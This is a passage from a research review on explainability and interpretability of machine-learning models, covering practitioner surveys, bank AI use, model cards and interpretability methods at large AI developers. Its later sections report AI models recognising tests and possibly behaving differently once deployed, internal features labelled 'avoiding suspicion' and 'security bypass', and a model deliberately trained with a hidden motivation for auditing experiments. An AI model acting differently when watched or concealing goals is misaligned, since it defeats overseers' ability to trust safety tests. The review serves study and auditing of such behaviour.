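Thirteen of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs, usually to win users' trust or satisfy regulators. Several, all of whom worked in industry, also wanted explanations to help debug their models. Four of the 14 people Habiba and colleagues interviewed said explainability was a legal or regulatory requirement in their current work.

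People in industry told Dhaini and colleagues that they struggled to work out what new rules such as the EU AI Act required of them, and that they wanted precise specifications. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), an early report on a study at Daimler Truck, also notes that practitioners get little support in turning explainability into requirements they can write down and check.

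### Why most interviewees found their methods insufficient

Eleven of the 15 people in language technology said their explanation methods were not sufficient for their goals. Most of them relied on SHAP, LIME or similar feature attributions. They most wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand, but many had trouble judging the quality of what they produced, because there were no agreed measures or benchmarks and human-written explanations to compare against were rare and expensive. They also complained that the methods needed too much computing power for the largest models and that volunteers and companies had stopped maintaining some of the software.

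Part of the trouble may be that people were using tools made for developers to convince other people. Habiba and colleagues found that data scientists used SHAP and LIME mainly for technical and legal colleagues. Of the seven people who aimed their explanations at end users, five had no standard practice, and the other two used plain language or built something of their own. Four of the eight people who explained models to engineers also reported no standard practice. But ten of the 14 named communication with non-technical people as a challenge, more than named any other. If the people in language technology mostly had methods that suit debugging, their dissatisfaction is easy to understand, since 13 of the 15 wanted to justify outputs.

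Satisfaction or dissatisfaction with a method does not prove whether it works. Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, reports three online surveys from Munich that illustrate this for satisfaction. In the first, 116 people, about half of them students, rated their need for explanations of 14 kinds of software. Those with a background in computer science wanted fewer explanations of ordinary programs, such as email, than the others did, but about as many explanations of software with AI in it.

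In the second survey, 17 students, developers and researchers studied examples of LIME and SHAP. About as many found the methods helpful as unhelpful, and two-thirds did not think the methods helped in deciding how far to trust a system. People with several years of data science experience were more confident that they could read the output.

The third survey tested whether explanations helped people find faults. Weber gave 21 participants a model of Californian house prices and planted two faults in the data. One replaced the income figures in a quarter of the records for expensive areas. The other swapped the labels of longitude, which matters a great deal to the price, and the number of households, which matters little. The explanations then showed latitude as very important and longitude as almost irrelevant, which should look odd because the two together determine location. Participants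 felt they understood the model and had confidence in it, yet only two found a fault using SHAP and only one using LIME.

Fourteen of the 21 were computer science students, so experienced developers might do better. The result still weakens the case for using explanations as debugging tools, because many people evidently miss faults less obvious than the one in the newsgroup classifier. Weber suggests that experienced developers may use explanations mostly to confirm what they already suspect.

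### Explainability against accuracy, privacy and safety

Habiba and colleagues asked what practitioners had to give up to make a system explainable. Nine of the 14 named security or privacy, seven named accuracy, and six named speed, cost or computing resources. One data scientist described a system that detects car insurance fraud. If the insurer explained in detail why it had flagged a claim, fraudsters could learn how to avoid detection, but an honest customer might have a legal right to some explanation.

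The seven who mentioned accuracy were reporting their experience or beliefs, and nobody measured the loss of accuracy. One said that "better explainability leads to poor results". If explainability means a readable model, the claim is more plausible for images and language than for tabular data. Another of the seven worked on real estate, where much of the data may be tabular. A post-hoc explanation leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, so whether there is a trade-off depends on which meaning the practitioner has in mind.

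Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) ran a larger survey for *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asking people in the United States to pick the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After attention checks, they had answers from 140 AI practitioners and 516 people representing the general public. *Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) lists the practitioners' five most popular choices from these data as fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability. The public's top five had performance in place of fairness.

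Practitioners therefore chose transparency more often than performance when no particular system was specified, but the order changes when people rate a particular system. In the survey's example of a bank that rejects loan applications automatically, the regression estimates imply that a typical practitioner would rate transparency at about 0.68 and performance at about 0.78, where higher numbers mean greater importance.

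"Transparency" in this survey also means something closer to explainability. Jakesch and colleagues told respondents that a transparent system "produces decisions that people can understand". When they asked respondents to choose between values, they paired transparency only with safety, and most people in every group chose safety. The survey therefore cannot show how practitioners would weigh transparency against accuracy.

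How the researchers recruited practitioners may also have affected the ranking. Of the original 175, 156 answered a call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one technology company. Half of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with a quarter of the public, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference explains about 27% of the gap in how the two groups valued fairness.

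A newer and much larger survey gives a different order. For *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) invited 8,000 Microsoft software developers in July 2025 and analysed 860 responses. The developers chose five of eight principles for the AI tools they use at work.

| Principle | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% |
| Privacy and security | 77% |
| Transparency | 72% |
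| Keeping to the user's goals | 68% |
| Accountability (tracing where output came from) | 67% |
| Steerability | 67% |
| Fairness | 32% |
| Inclusiveness | 32% |

If everyone had chosen at random, 62.5% would have picked each principle, so transparency did somewhat better than chance. Developers with more experience of AI were more likely to choose it. Their comments suggest they wanted to check a tool's assumptions and catch its mistakes. One felt accountable for whatever the AI had done, so wanted it to explain its actions.

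Fairness came first among the practitioners in 2022 but joint last here, probably because these developers were answering as users. A coding assistant that makes up a function wastes their time, but few people expect it to discriminate against them. Fairness was more popular for work that involves other people, such as documentation and mentoring. The developers might rank the principles quite differently for a credit model they were building, so the survey is weak evidence about what they would demand of their own products.

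People may not reason from such lists of values at all. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2026) presented three dilemmas about using AI agents in manufacturing to 11 people who develop, market or sell agents. The researchers expected them to weigh the 12 values from the 2022 survey, but most rarely did. Many argued from the law, company policy or business practice. One software engineer held that responsibility lies with the people who use a tool, and asked whether a note-taking program would be to blame if someone used it to plan a robbery. Eleven interviews are too few to say how common reasoning from rules and business practice is. If it is widespread, though, customers' contracts or regulators' rules may do more to make models explainable than developers' values do.

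### Differences by stakes, sector and role

The stakes of a system seem to affect how highly people rate transparency more than whether they are practitioners. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the baseline rating of transparency was 0.77 for a loan system, and the rating for a medical system did not differ detectably. The rating was 0.16 lower than the baseline for a system that recommends films and 0.08 lower for one that chooses advertisements. Practitioners rated transparency 0.09 lower than the public did.

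Two of Habiba and colleagues' interviewees made the same distinction, saying that the right balance depends on the application. An application that handles private data may need explanations even if providing them makes the system less accurate, while people who search the internet mostly want good results. High stakes do not always make explanations the priority, however. When respondents to the 2022 survey had to choose between safety and transparency, they leaned further towards safety for the medical system than for the loan system.

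Within a sector, what people want from an explanation depends on what they can do with it. A data scientist in healthcare told Hong and colleagues that doctors always look at the same five things, so a model has to address those, and that a ranking of 200 features would be useless to them. Another data scientist, at a social media company, built a model to predict which users would return, but cared less about its accuracy than about learning what kept them coming back.

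Bank staff who sell loans were often more curious than the customers about why a model had refused an application. They wanted to grant more loans, and an explanation might suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. The participants in Chan's experiments, who had less to gain from explanations, often avoided them.

Differences between jobs are harder to establish. Habiba and colleagues report that data scientists adapt their explanations to the audience, while architects and safety engineers talk more about risk and ethics. But they interviewed only one safety expert and one ethics specialist, whose answers may not reflect their professions. The 2022 survey, which is better suited to this question, found that respondents who knew about research on user experience rated transparency higher, while familiarity with machine learning made no detectable difference.

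### Disclosure, which researchers seldom ask about

These studies cover explanations much more than disclosure. Dhaini and colleagues asked people to define explainability and interpretability, but not transparency. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports 20 interviews in which people were asked whether explanations were available for the AI systems they worked with, and for which tasks explanations mattered more. The 2022 survey did include the word "transparency", but defined it as understandable decisions. None of these researchers asked whether a company should publish its training data, its test results or a record of harm. Smith and colleagues did ask builders about public documentation and independent audits.

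When researchers ask practitioners about interpretability, they usually ask only for a definition. After the opening questions, Dhaini and colleagues use "explainability" for both interpretability and explainability. The seven people who called explainability a main requirement may therefore have needed a readable model, reasons for its outputs, or either. One interviewee in financial services used decision trees because they can be read directly, so the difference matters to at least some practitioners.

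Practitioners bring up disclosure even when nobody asks about it. Nine of the 14 people who spoke to Habiba and colleagues said that companies should tell users about a product's limitations and worst cases, partly to reduce the companies' legal liability. One of the 14 also warned that access to a system's training code and data would help attackers. These views are compatible because a company can disclose a product's faults without releasing its code and data. A survey that asked about each kind of disclosure separately would reveal more about what practitioners want than another general question about "transparency".

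## How much of this work happens in routine model development?

Practitioners who call explainability a requirement may still release models that nobody has explained. There appears to be no count, for any country or industry, of how many of the models put into use in a year had their logic read, their outputs explained or their limits published. Researchers have instead counted firms, users of explanation tools, model cards and research papers. Their results range from 81% to less than 1%, largely because they measured different activities and used different denominators.

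### Four in five financial firms

The highest figure comes from British finance. For the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those used some explainability method, which is about 71 firms, or six in ten of all respondents. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs (72%), and Shapley values (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

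A firm counts towards the 81% even if it applies only one method to one model, so the figure doesn't show what share of AI uses are explained. The median firm had nine uses for AI, and the median large UK bank had 39. Suppose 100 firms have nine uses each, and 81 of them use an explainability method. Explanations could cover anywhere from 81 of the 900 uses (9%), if each of those firms explains only one, to 729 (81%), if they explain them all. The regulators did count individual uses by type of model, importance and degree of automation, so they could ask in the same way which uses come with explanations.

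A model may count as explained even if it received little attention. Gradient boosting, which produces boosted trees, accounted for 32% of all reported uses, more than any other type of model. Its standard software can calculate feature importance as a by-product of training, so a firm could truthfully report using feature importance even if nobody there had ever acted on a ranking.

For comparison, 88% of the firms using AI reported monitoring accuracy or a similar measure. Among these firms, explaining models looks almost as common as measuring how well they work. This is unlikely to hold for individual models, since developers calculate accuracy for practically every model they train.

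Of the roughly 100 firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the technologies and 34% a complete one. Some of the firms with a partial understanding must have used explainability methods. The 81% figure comes from the 88 firms already using AI, of which about 17 used no explainability method. Even if those firms and the roughly 12 still planning to use AI all had a partial understanding, they would account for only about 29 of the 46 firms that did, leaving about 17 that used explainability methods.

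Firms attributed their partial understanding mainly to using models from outside suppliers, which made up a third of all uses. A bank can explain such a model's outputs without understanding the model or having transparency about how it was built. LIME, for example, needs only the model's outputs for altered inputs, so a bank could produce a chart explaining every decision without knowing what data the supplier used for training.

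The survey contains less about interpretability. More than half of the firms tested how complex their models were, and tests designed for AI tended to cover interpretability as well as factors such as the number of parameters. Some firms therefore consider interpretability when they assess a model, but it is unclear how often this leads them to choose a simpler one.

### What had changed by 2026

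The regulators published a newer edition in October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators warned against comparing the results directly with earlier editions because the respondents and scope had changed. Still, two results suggest that the 81% from 2024 is a poor guide to current practice.

Generative AI has spread and made up 56% of all reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large pretrained models on which most generative AI relies, made up only 17% of uses. Feature importance and Shapley values suit models that take a table of named inputs, such as income and debt. A chatbot's input is a long text, and a score for each word does little to explain why it gave a particular answer. A firm may therefore still use Shapley values to explain its credit model but have no comparable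 explanation for most of its newer systems.

The second is the growing role of suppliers. They provided 39% of the systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly material, meaning that a fault could seriously affect the business. That 53% was up from 35% two years earlier. Limited transparency into the systems held back the use of outside AI, according to 34% of respondents. In 2024, suppliers provided 65% of the AI used in human resources and 64% in risk and compliance, two areas where someone is likely to ask for reasons.

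In the newer survey, 94% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

### What users of explanation methods do

In *Position*, Michal Moshkovitz and colleagues urge researchers to settle what explanations are for before inventing more methods. They asked 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Eighteen had used inherently interpretable models, and nine of those had used no post-hoc methods. The paper reports those nine people's answers separately. The other 34 had all used post-hoc methods.

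The 34 participants are a poor sample of ordinary development, because 24 worked in academia and only six in industry. The researchers also asked specifically about projects that involved explanation, so the answers cannot show how many projects don't involve it. The answers are more useful for showing how people choose explanation methods and whether they check the results.

Eighteen of the 34 respondents chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and only 10 because rigorous research supported it. Respondents could give several reasons. Twenty-four used feature attribution, but they named 16 different techniques. Eight said they had not known which method to choose, and nine said they had not known how to set a method's parameters.

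The most common goals were understanding patterns in the data and enhancing trust, each mentioned by 20 people, followed by debugging, mentioned by 18. Only three people (8.8%) mentioned complying with regulations. That share is probably higher in industry, since academics seldom answer to a regulator, and it was higher in the interviews by Habiba and colleagues.

The table shows how the 34 respondents checked whether their explanations were correct. They could choose more than one answer.

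| Check | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 4 | 11.8% |
| None, but expected explanations to be correct because they looked as expected | 5 | 14.7% |
| None, and unsure whether they were correct | 3 | 8.8% |

The last two rows total 23.5%, but the share of people who never tested faithfulness may be higher. The most common check, comparing an explanation with expert knowledge, tests whether the explanation is plausible, not whether it describes the model. A doctor using this check might have rejected a faithful explanation of the pneumonia networks and accepted an unfaithful one that listed asthma as a danger.

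Nevertheless, 26 of the 34 users (76.5%) said that the methods helped with their goals either significantly (15) or moderately (11), and only one said that they did not help at all. But fifteen of the 34 also said that they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, so at least seven of the 26 must have found the methods helpful without knowing how to check them. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take the survey.

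Of the nine people who used only interpretable models, seven said the models helped significantly and two said they helped moderately. These ratings were even higher than the other group's, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance. None of the nine used a quantitative measure to check correctness, which makes sense because a readable model needs no separate explanation that might misdescribe it.

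### Traces in public code

Public code records what developers did rather than what they remember or choose to report, but the evidence drawn from it so far is thin. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) counted the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to ten explanation methods. SHAP and LIME had the most, and their totals were still growing. But starring a tool takes one click, and a person who stars it may never run it. The count also leaves out projects whose developers used no explanation method, so it can't show what share of projects use one.

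A better measure would be the share of public projects that train a model and also run an explanation tool on it. No one seems to have published this figure. It would still miss private code, where companies build most of their products, and it would count developers who ran a tool once and ignored its output.

### Which parts of a model card developers leave empty

Disclosure is easier to measure, because anyone can check what a developer has published. Hugging Face, one of the largest sites for sharing models, uses model cards as its standard document. According to *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), companies such as Google and Salesforce have also adopted cards for their public models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face as it stood on 1 October 2022, when it held 74,970 model repositories from 20,455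 accounts.

Of these repositories, 32,111 had a card. The rate depends on what one counts:

- 43% of the repositories had a card;
- 31% of the accounts had published at least one card;
- 90.5% of downloads were of models with a card.

The last figure matters most to people who download models, and it means they will usually find a card. The first two better reflect developers' habits. Few people downloaded the undocumented models, so many of these may have been exercises or private experiments, which makes the low rate of documentation across repositories less worrying than it looks.

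The cards themselves were often incomplete. Liang and colleagues used software to search for keywords that mark each of the usual sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Including repositories without a card, only about 7% of all models had a section on limitations, and about 7% had one on evaluation. These are the sections a hospital or lender would need most, because they describe how well a model works and when it fails. Even among the 100 most downloaded models, fewer than half had either section. The gap between these sections and training sections was also widening. The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the shares for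 limitations and evaluation were falling.

A section can be present but contain little information. Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in each section by theme. Of the evaluation sections, 37.8% described the test data and 26.9% gave results, although the software may have missed results in other forms, such as tables. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide differences between groups, such as a credit model making twice as many mistakes about young applicants as about older ones.

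These figures date from before the release of ChatGPT, when the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so they cannot be taken as current rates. Most of the builders whom Smith and colleagues surveyed had heard of model cards, so ignorance of the format is probably not the problem now, if it ever was.

### Who tests explanations on people?

Research papers are indirect evidence about product development, since researchers use many of the same tools as developers and often have more time to check the results. If researchers seldom test whether explanations work, developers with deadlines are unlikely to test them more often.

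In the second half of their study, Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, 56% tested the faithfulness of explanations, 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined what explanations should achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 22. With such a small sample, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%, so the figures are rough, especially the two 11% ones.

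*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) gives a far lower figure for tests with people. It found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, included some form of human evaluation. But it checked only the 253 papers that explicitly used terms such as "user experiments" or "end-user feedback", so the figure could not have exceeded 1.4% and is best read as a minimum. The 11% refers to a few selective conferences, where authors may be under more pressure to test their methods. The analysis behind the 11% also found user studies in 19% to 20% of the related papers at one conference on computer vision and one on language. Even at 20%, about four in five papers did not test their explanations with people.

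Papers that apply an existing explanation method are closer to routine development than papers that invent one. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 applied papers and concluded that most models presented as explainable came without an evaluation of the explanation method. Evaluation was common only when researchers proposed a new method or compared several.

Researchers who apply a method may assume that its inventors have tested it. This is risky, because a method that works well on one dataset can fail on another, as Cickovic and Serafino found with correlated features. A lender therefore needs to test the method on its own data.

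### How well people use the tools

The best-known studies of how practitioners use explanation tools date from 2020 to 2022, before chatbots became common. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied whether data scientists could use SHAP and a package for GAMs to uncover common problems in building and testing models. They observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and often misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

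The study's inclusion of GAMs matters for the argument over interpretable models because people can misread a model's own curves, just as they can misread a chart produced afterwards. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that Kaur's participants could be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood, which is a reason to be careful with the high satisfaction that Moshkovitz and colleagues found.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satya Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed about the same prediction. When the researchers showed such conflicts to data scientists, many resolved them with improvised rules of thumb. If developers mostly choose methods for ease, the reasons a refused applicant receives may depend on which software was easiest to install.

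For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people at a range of organisations about who received explanations. They found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging the models rather than the people the models affected. The audience may have widened since. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 users, of whom 21 aimed their explanations at machine learning researchers and practitioners, 17 at experts in other fields and 10 at non-experts. But most respondents were academics, so the apparent change could come from who was surveyed.

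More recent tests give little sign that the tools have become easier to use. *More Questions than Answers?* (2024) describes a team that built SHAP and LIME into a web application for cybersecurity analysts, whose work includes testing software for problems. A neural network classified files of Python code, and the application highlighted the words that had counted for or against each classification. The analysts struggled to understand the highlighting. The team was asked to explain the network after others had built it, so it could use only methods that work on a finished model.

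Few participants in Weber's 2025 experiment found the planted faults, which suggests the same about model builders. Most of those participants were students, but the working data scientists in Kaur's study also had trouble.

### Why is there not more of it?

The usual explanations for low use are that developers lack time, nobody rewards the work, the methods are poor, or most models don't need explaining. Each explanation fits the evidence for a different part of the work.

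Lack of time explains missing documentation less well than one might expect. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words, and one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, needed about 40 minutes per card. Forty minutes is a small part of the effort of building a model that thousands of people download.

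But the 40 minutes covers only writing down what the developer already knows. A developer who has never tested a model on different groups of people has no such results to report. Hugging Face's research found that users considered the sections on limitations and intended uses the hardest to write, whereas the training settings are already in the developer's code. Automation can make a section more common. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 appear to have got it from software that builds models and drafts part of the card. Without those 542, the section would have appeared in 0.3% of cards instead of 2%.

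Lack of time better explains why tests are missing. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. Of their 34 respondents, 13 had trouble fitting explanation methods into their work and ten lacked the necessary computing resources or data. Only four could not find ready-to-use software. Practitioners can now get an explanation fairly easily, but they still have to check whether it is right.

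Incentives seem to matter as well. The 42 new model cards gave Liang and colleagues a chance to test whether documentation brings a developer any benefit. They compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after publication with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

effect = (change for models with new cards) − (change for the other models)

Subtracting the change in downloads for the other models from the change for the documented ones removes any general rise or fall. If downloads rose by 12% for the documented models and 5% for the others, for example, the effect would be seven percentage points. Liang and colleagues found a moderate increase. A developer who wants users therefore has some reason to write a card, but many may not know this, and a company whose model is for internal use gains no downloads.

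Other incentives discourage practitioners from trying to understand their models. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports a June and July 2026 survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries. It found that 63% would consider less transparent AI if it performed better, and only 18% said their banks had fully working governance processes for AI models. The software companies SAS and Microsoft sponsored the research, and the executives who would consider this trade may not have made it. Still, a data scientist whose managers hold this view has little reason to spend a week on a more readable model.

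Nahar and colleagues' experiment offers more direct evidence. The graded students complied more often with most of the policy's requirements but still wrote explanations full of jargon. Rewards seem to work better for getting people to include required information than for getting them to write well.

The complaint that the methods are poor is harder to assess. Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed considered their methods insufficient, while most of the users Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed found theirs helpful. Both results can be right, because a feature ranking may be good enough for a researcher exploring a dataset but useless to a company that must justify a decision to a customer. Both studies also leave out people who tried an explanation method once and gave up, whose experience would be the most useful evidence on this complaint.

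Finally, developers may often be right to skip this work. In the 2024 survey of financial firms, the firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low in materiality, and the most common purpose was to improve internal processes. By 2026, the most widespread AI agents in these firms helped staff with office work and coding. Few people need a faithful explanation of why a tool misfiled an email. A developer who chooses a small decision tree may also have no need for SHAP, but a survey that counts only post-hoc methods would record this as a failure to explain.

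This argument does not apply to the 16% of uses that firms rated highly material in 2024. Somebody probably does need to understand the model in these cases, and suppliers now provide more than half of such systems. The obstacle may be a contract that gives the bank no access to the model or its training data, rather than a lack of time or methods.

Regulators could find out which cause matters most by asking firms about individual models. If firms explain their important models and skip the trivial ones, the low overall rate mostly reflects good judgement. If they explain the models they build but not the ones they buy, better access to purchased models would help more than better methods. If they produce explanations for important models but never test them, the next survey should collect test results instead of method names.

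## What do developers of the largest AI models do about each demand?

A bank that buys a language model can know only what the developer has found out about it and will share. The largest developers are best placed to meet the three demands because they have money, skilled staff and full access to their own models.

### Turning a model's internal numbers into sentences

Each layer of a language model represents each word of a text as a long list of numbers called an activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to know what these lists stand for. For several years, one of their main tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a few recurring components, which people or other models then label.

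Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that produces sentences instead of components. It uses three copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one word, in a layer somewhat past the middle.
2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives that activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
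3. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to work out the original activation.
4. The researchers compare the original with the reconstruction. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close matches and adjusts the reconstructor to make the matches closer.

Nobody knows what an activation means, so the researchers have no correct description to train on, and the quality of the match takes its place. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the technical paper on the method, measure the match with

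fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A high score does not guarantee a true description. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text leading up to each activation. That stage alone produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Much of the final score may therefore come from information a person could get by reading the text.

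The researchers got better evidence by editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and ended the next line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had prepared the rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. With a large enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

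Anthropic has also used the method for debugging. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. As with the newsgroup classifier, the explanation only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could check the data.

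Anthropic calls this interpretability, but in one respect it is closer to explainability, because a separate network, which nobody can follow, writes an account of the model. The account can also be wrong. One description of the rhyme quoted a sentence about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme of the text, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions at neighbouring words. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The method also takes too much computation to run on everything a model does, since it generates hundreds of words for every activation.

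### Has interpretability affected a release?

When large developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which is similar to a model card but much longer and covers the model's abilities and safety test results. Interpretability took on a larger role in Anthropic's cards during 2026. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods", including sparse autoencoders, to investigate the model's behaviour. For the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network and looked for components that had influenced the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

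By the time of Claude Mythos 5.2, this work included a scored test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. One of the scores covers signs that the model is treating the situation as a test. For a score of 6 or more, the internal readings must connect this awareness to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

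A model that recognises tests may behave differently once customers are using it, so this figure affects how far readers should trust the other results in the card. But as Cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how much less to trust the safety tests.

There appears to be no public case of an interpretability finding stopping or delaying a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity tests, and released the models anyway. Interpretability may help explain such incidents, but the models' behaviour prompted this change.

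Current methods would also be a weak basis for declaring a model safe. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation, which led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips, among dozens of other odd habits. AI agents then tried to discover the motivation. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they could read natural-language descriptions of the model's activations, and less than 3% of the time when they couldn't. Such descriptions can help an auditor find a hidden motivation, but the agents failed so often even with them that finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has none.

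Most of the public evidence that developers use interpretability in pre-release testing comes from Anthropic. Google DeepMind has its own interpretability team, discussed below. The Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot contribute by publishing the weights of models on which outside researchers run many of their experiments.

### Full understanding or practical results?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an April 2025 essay that interpretability research is urgent. He described people's ignorance of how AI systems work as "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He said recent advances might make it possible to understand these systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful. He treated interpretability as a race, so a method that matured too late would lose much of its value.

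In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks, the most ambitious version of this work, because they had come to doubt it was the best use of their time. They now choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, prefer those where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress by experiment. An earlier post in the same series reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

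The team is less sceptical than Krishnan, since it still thinks looking inside models can be worthwhile, but it doubts that complete understanding should be the goal. It wants to know whether an interpretability method does a job, such as detecting a harmful request, better than a simpler method would.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, built up from interpretable components. It now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other systems have behaved badly in serious ways and investigators need to find out why. The urgency in Amodei's essay remains, but it is now a reason to pursue partial methods that are ready to use.

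### Are individual neurons readable after all?

Meanwhile, other researchers reported that networks might be easier to understand than either team had assumed. A neuron is a unit in a network that outputs one number. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would correspond to a recognisable concept, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers built sparse autoencoders largely to separate those concepts.

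Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find some of the original examples. From preliminary checks of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

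Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference. Cammarata also shows that apparently unrelated jobs can have a common origin. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", where those letters aren't adjacent. Someone who had not watched the neuron develop might count two jobs where Cammarata counts one, so the 90% is uncertain, and Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number.

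A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), depends less on such judgements because it tests predictions. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another Alibaba model, then gave the descriptions to a judge model.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Use the description to stand in for a neuron that the researchers had switched off | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired |
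| Switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs | The model's prediction error rose by 2.9% |

The 95% figure comes from a fairly easy test. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell passages about Colorado from random text, but might struggle if the other passages were about Utah. The 73% figure is more impressive because a vague description would not reproduce what a neuron does on each word, but it covers only the neuron's strong outputs.

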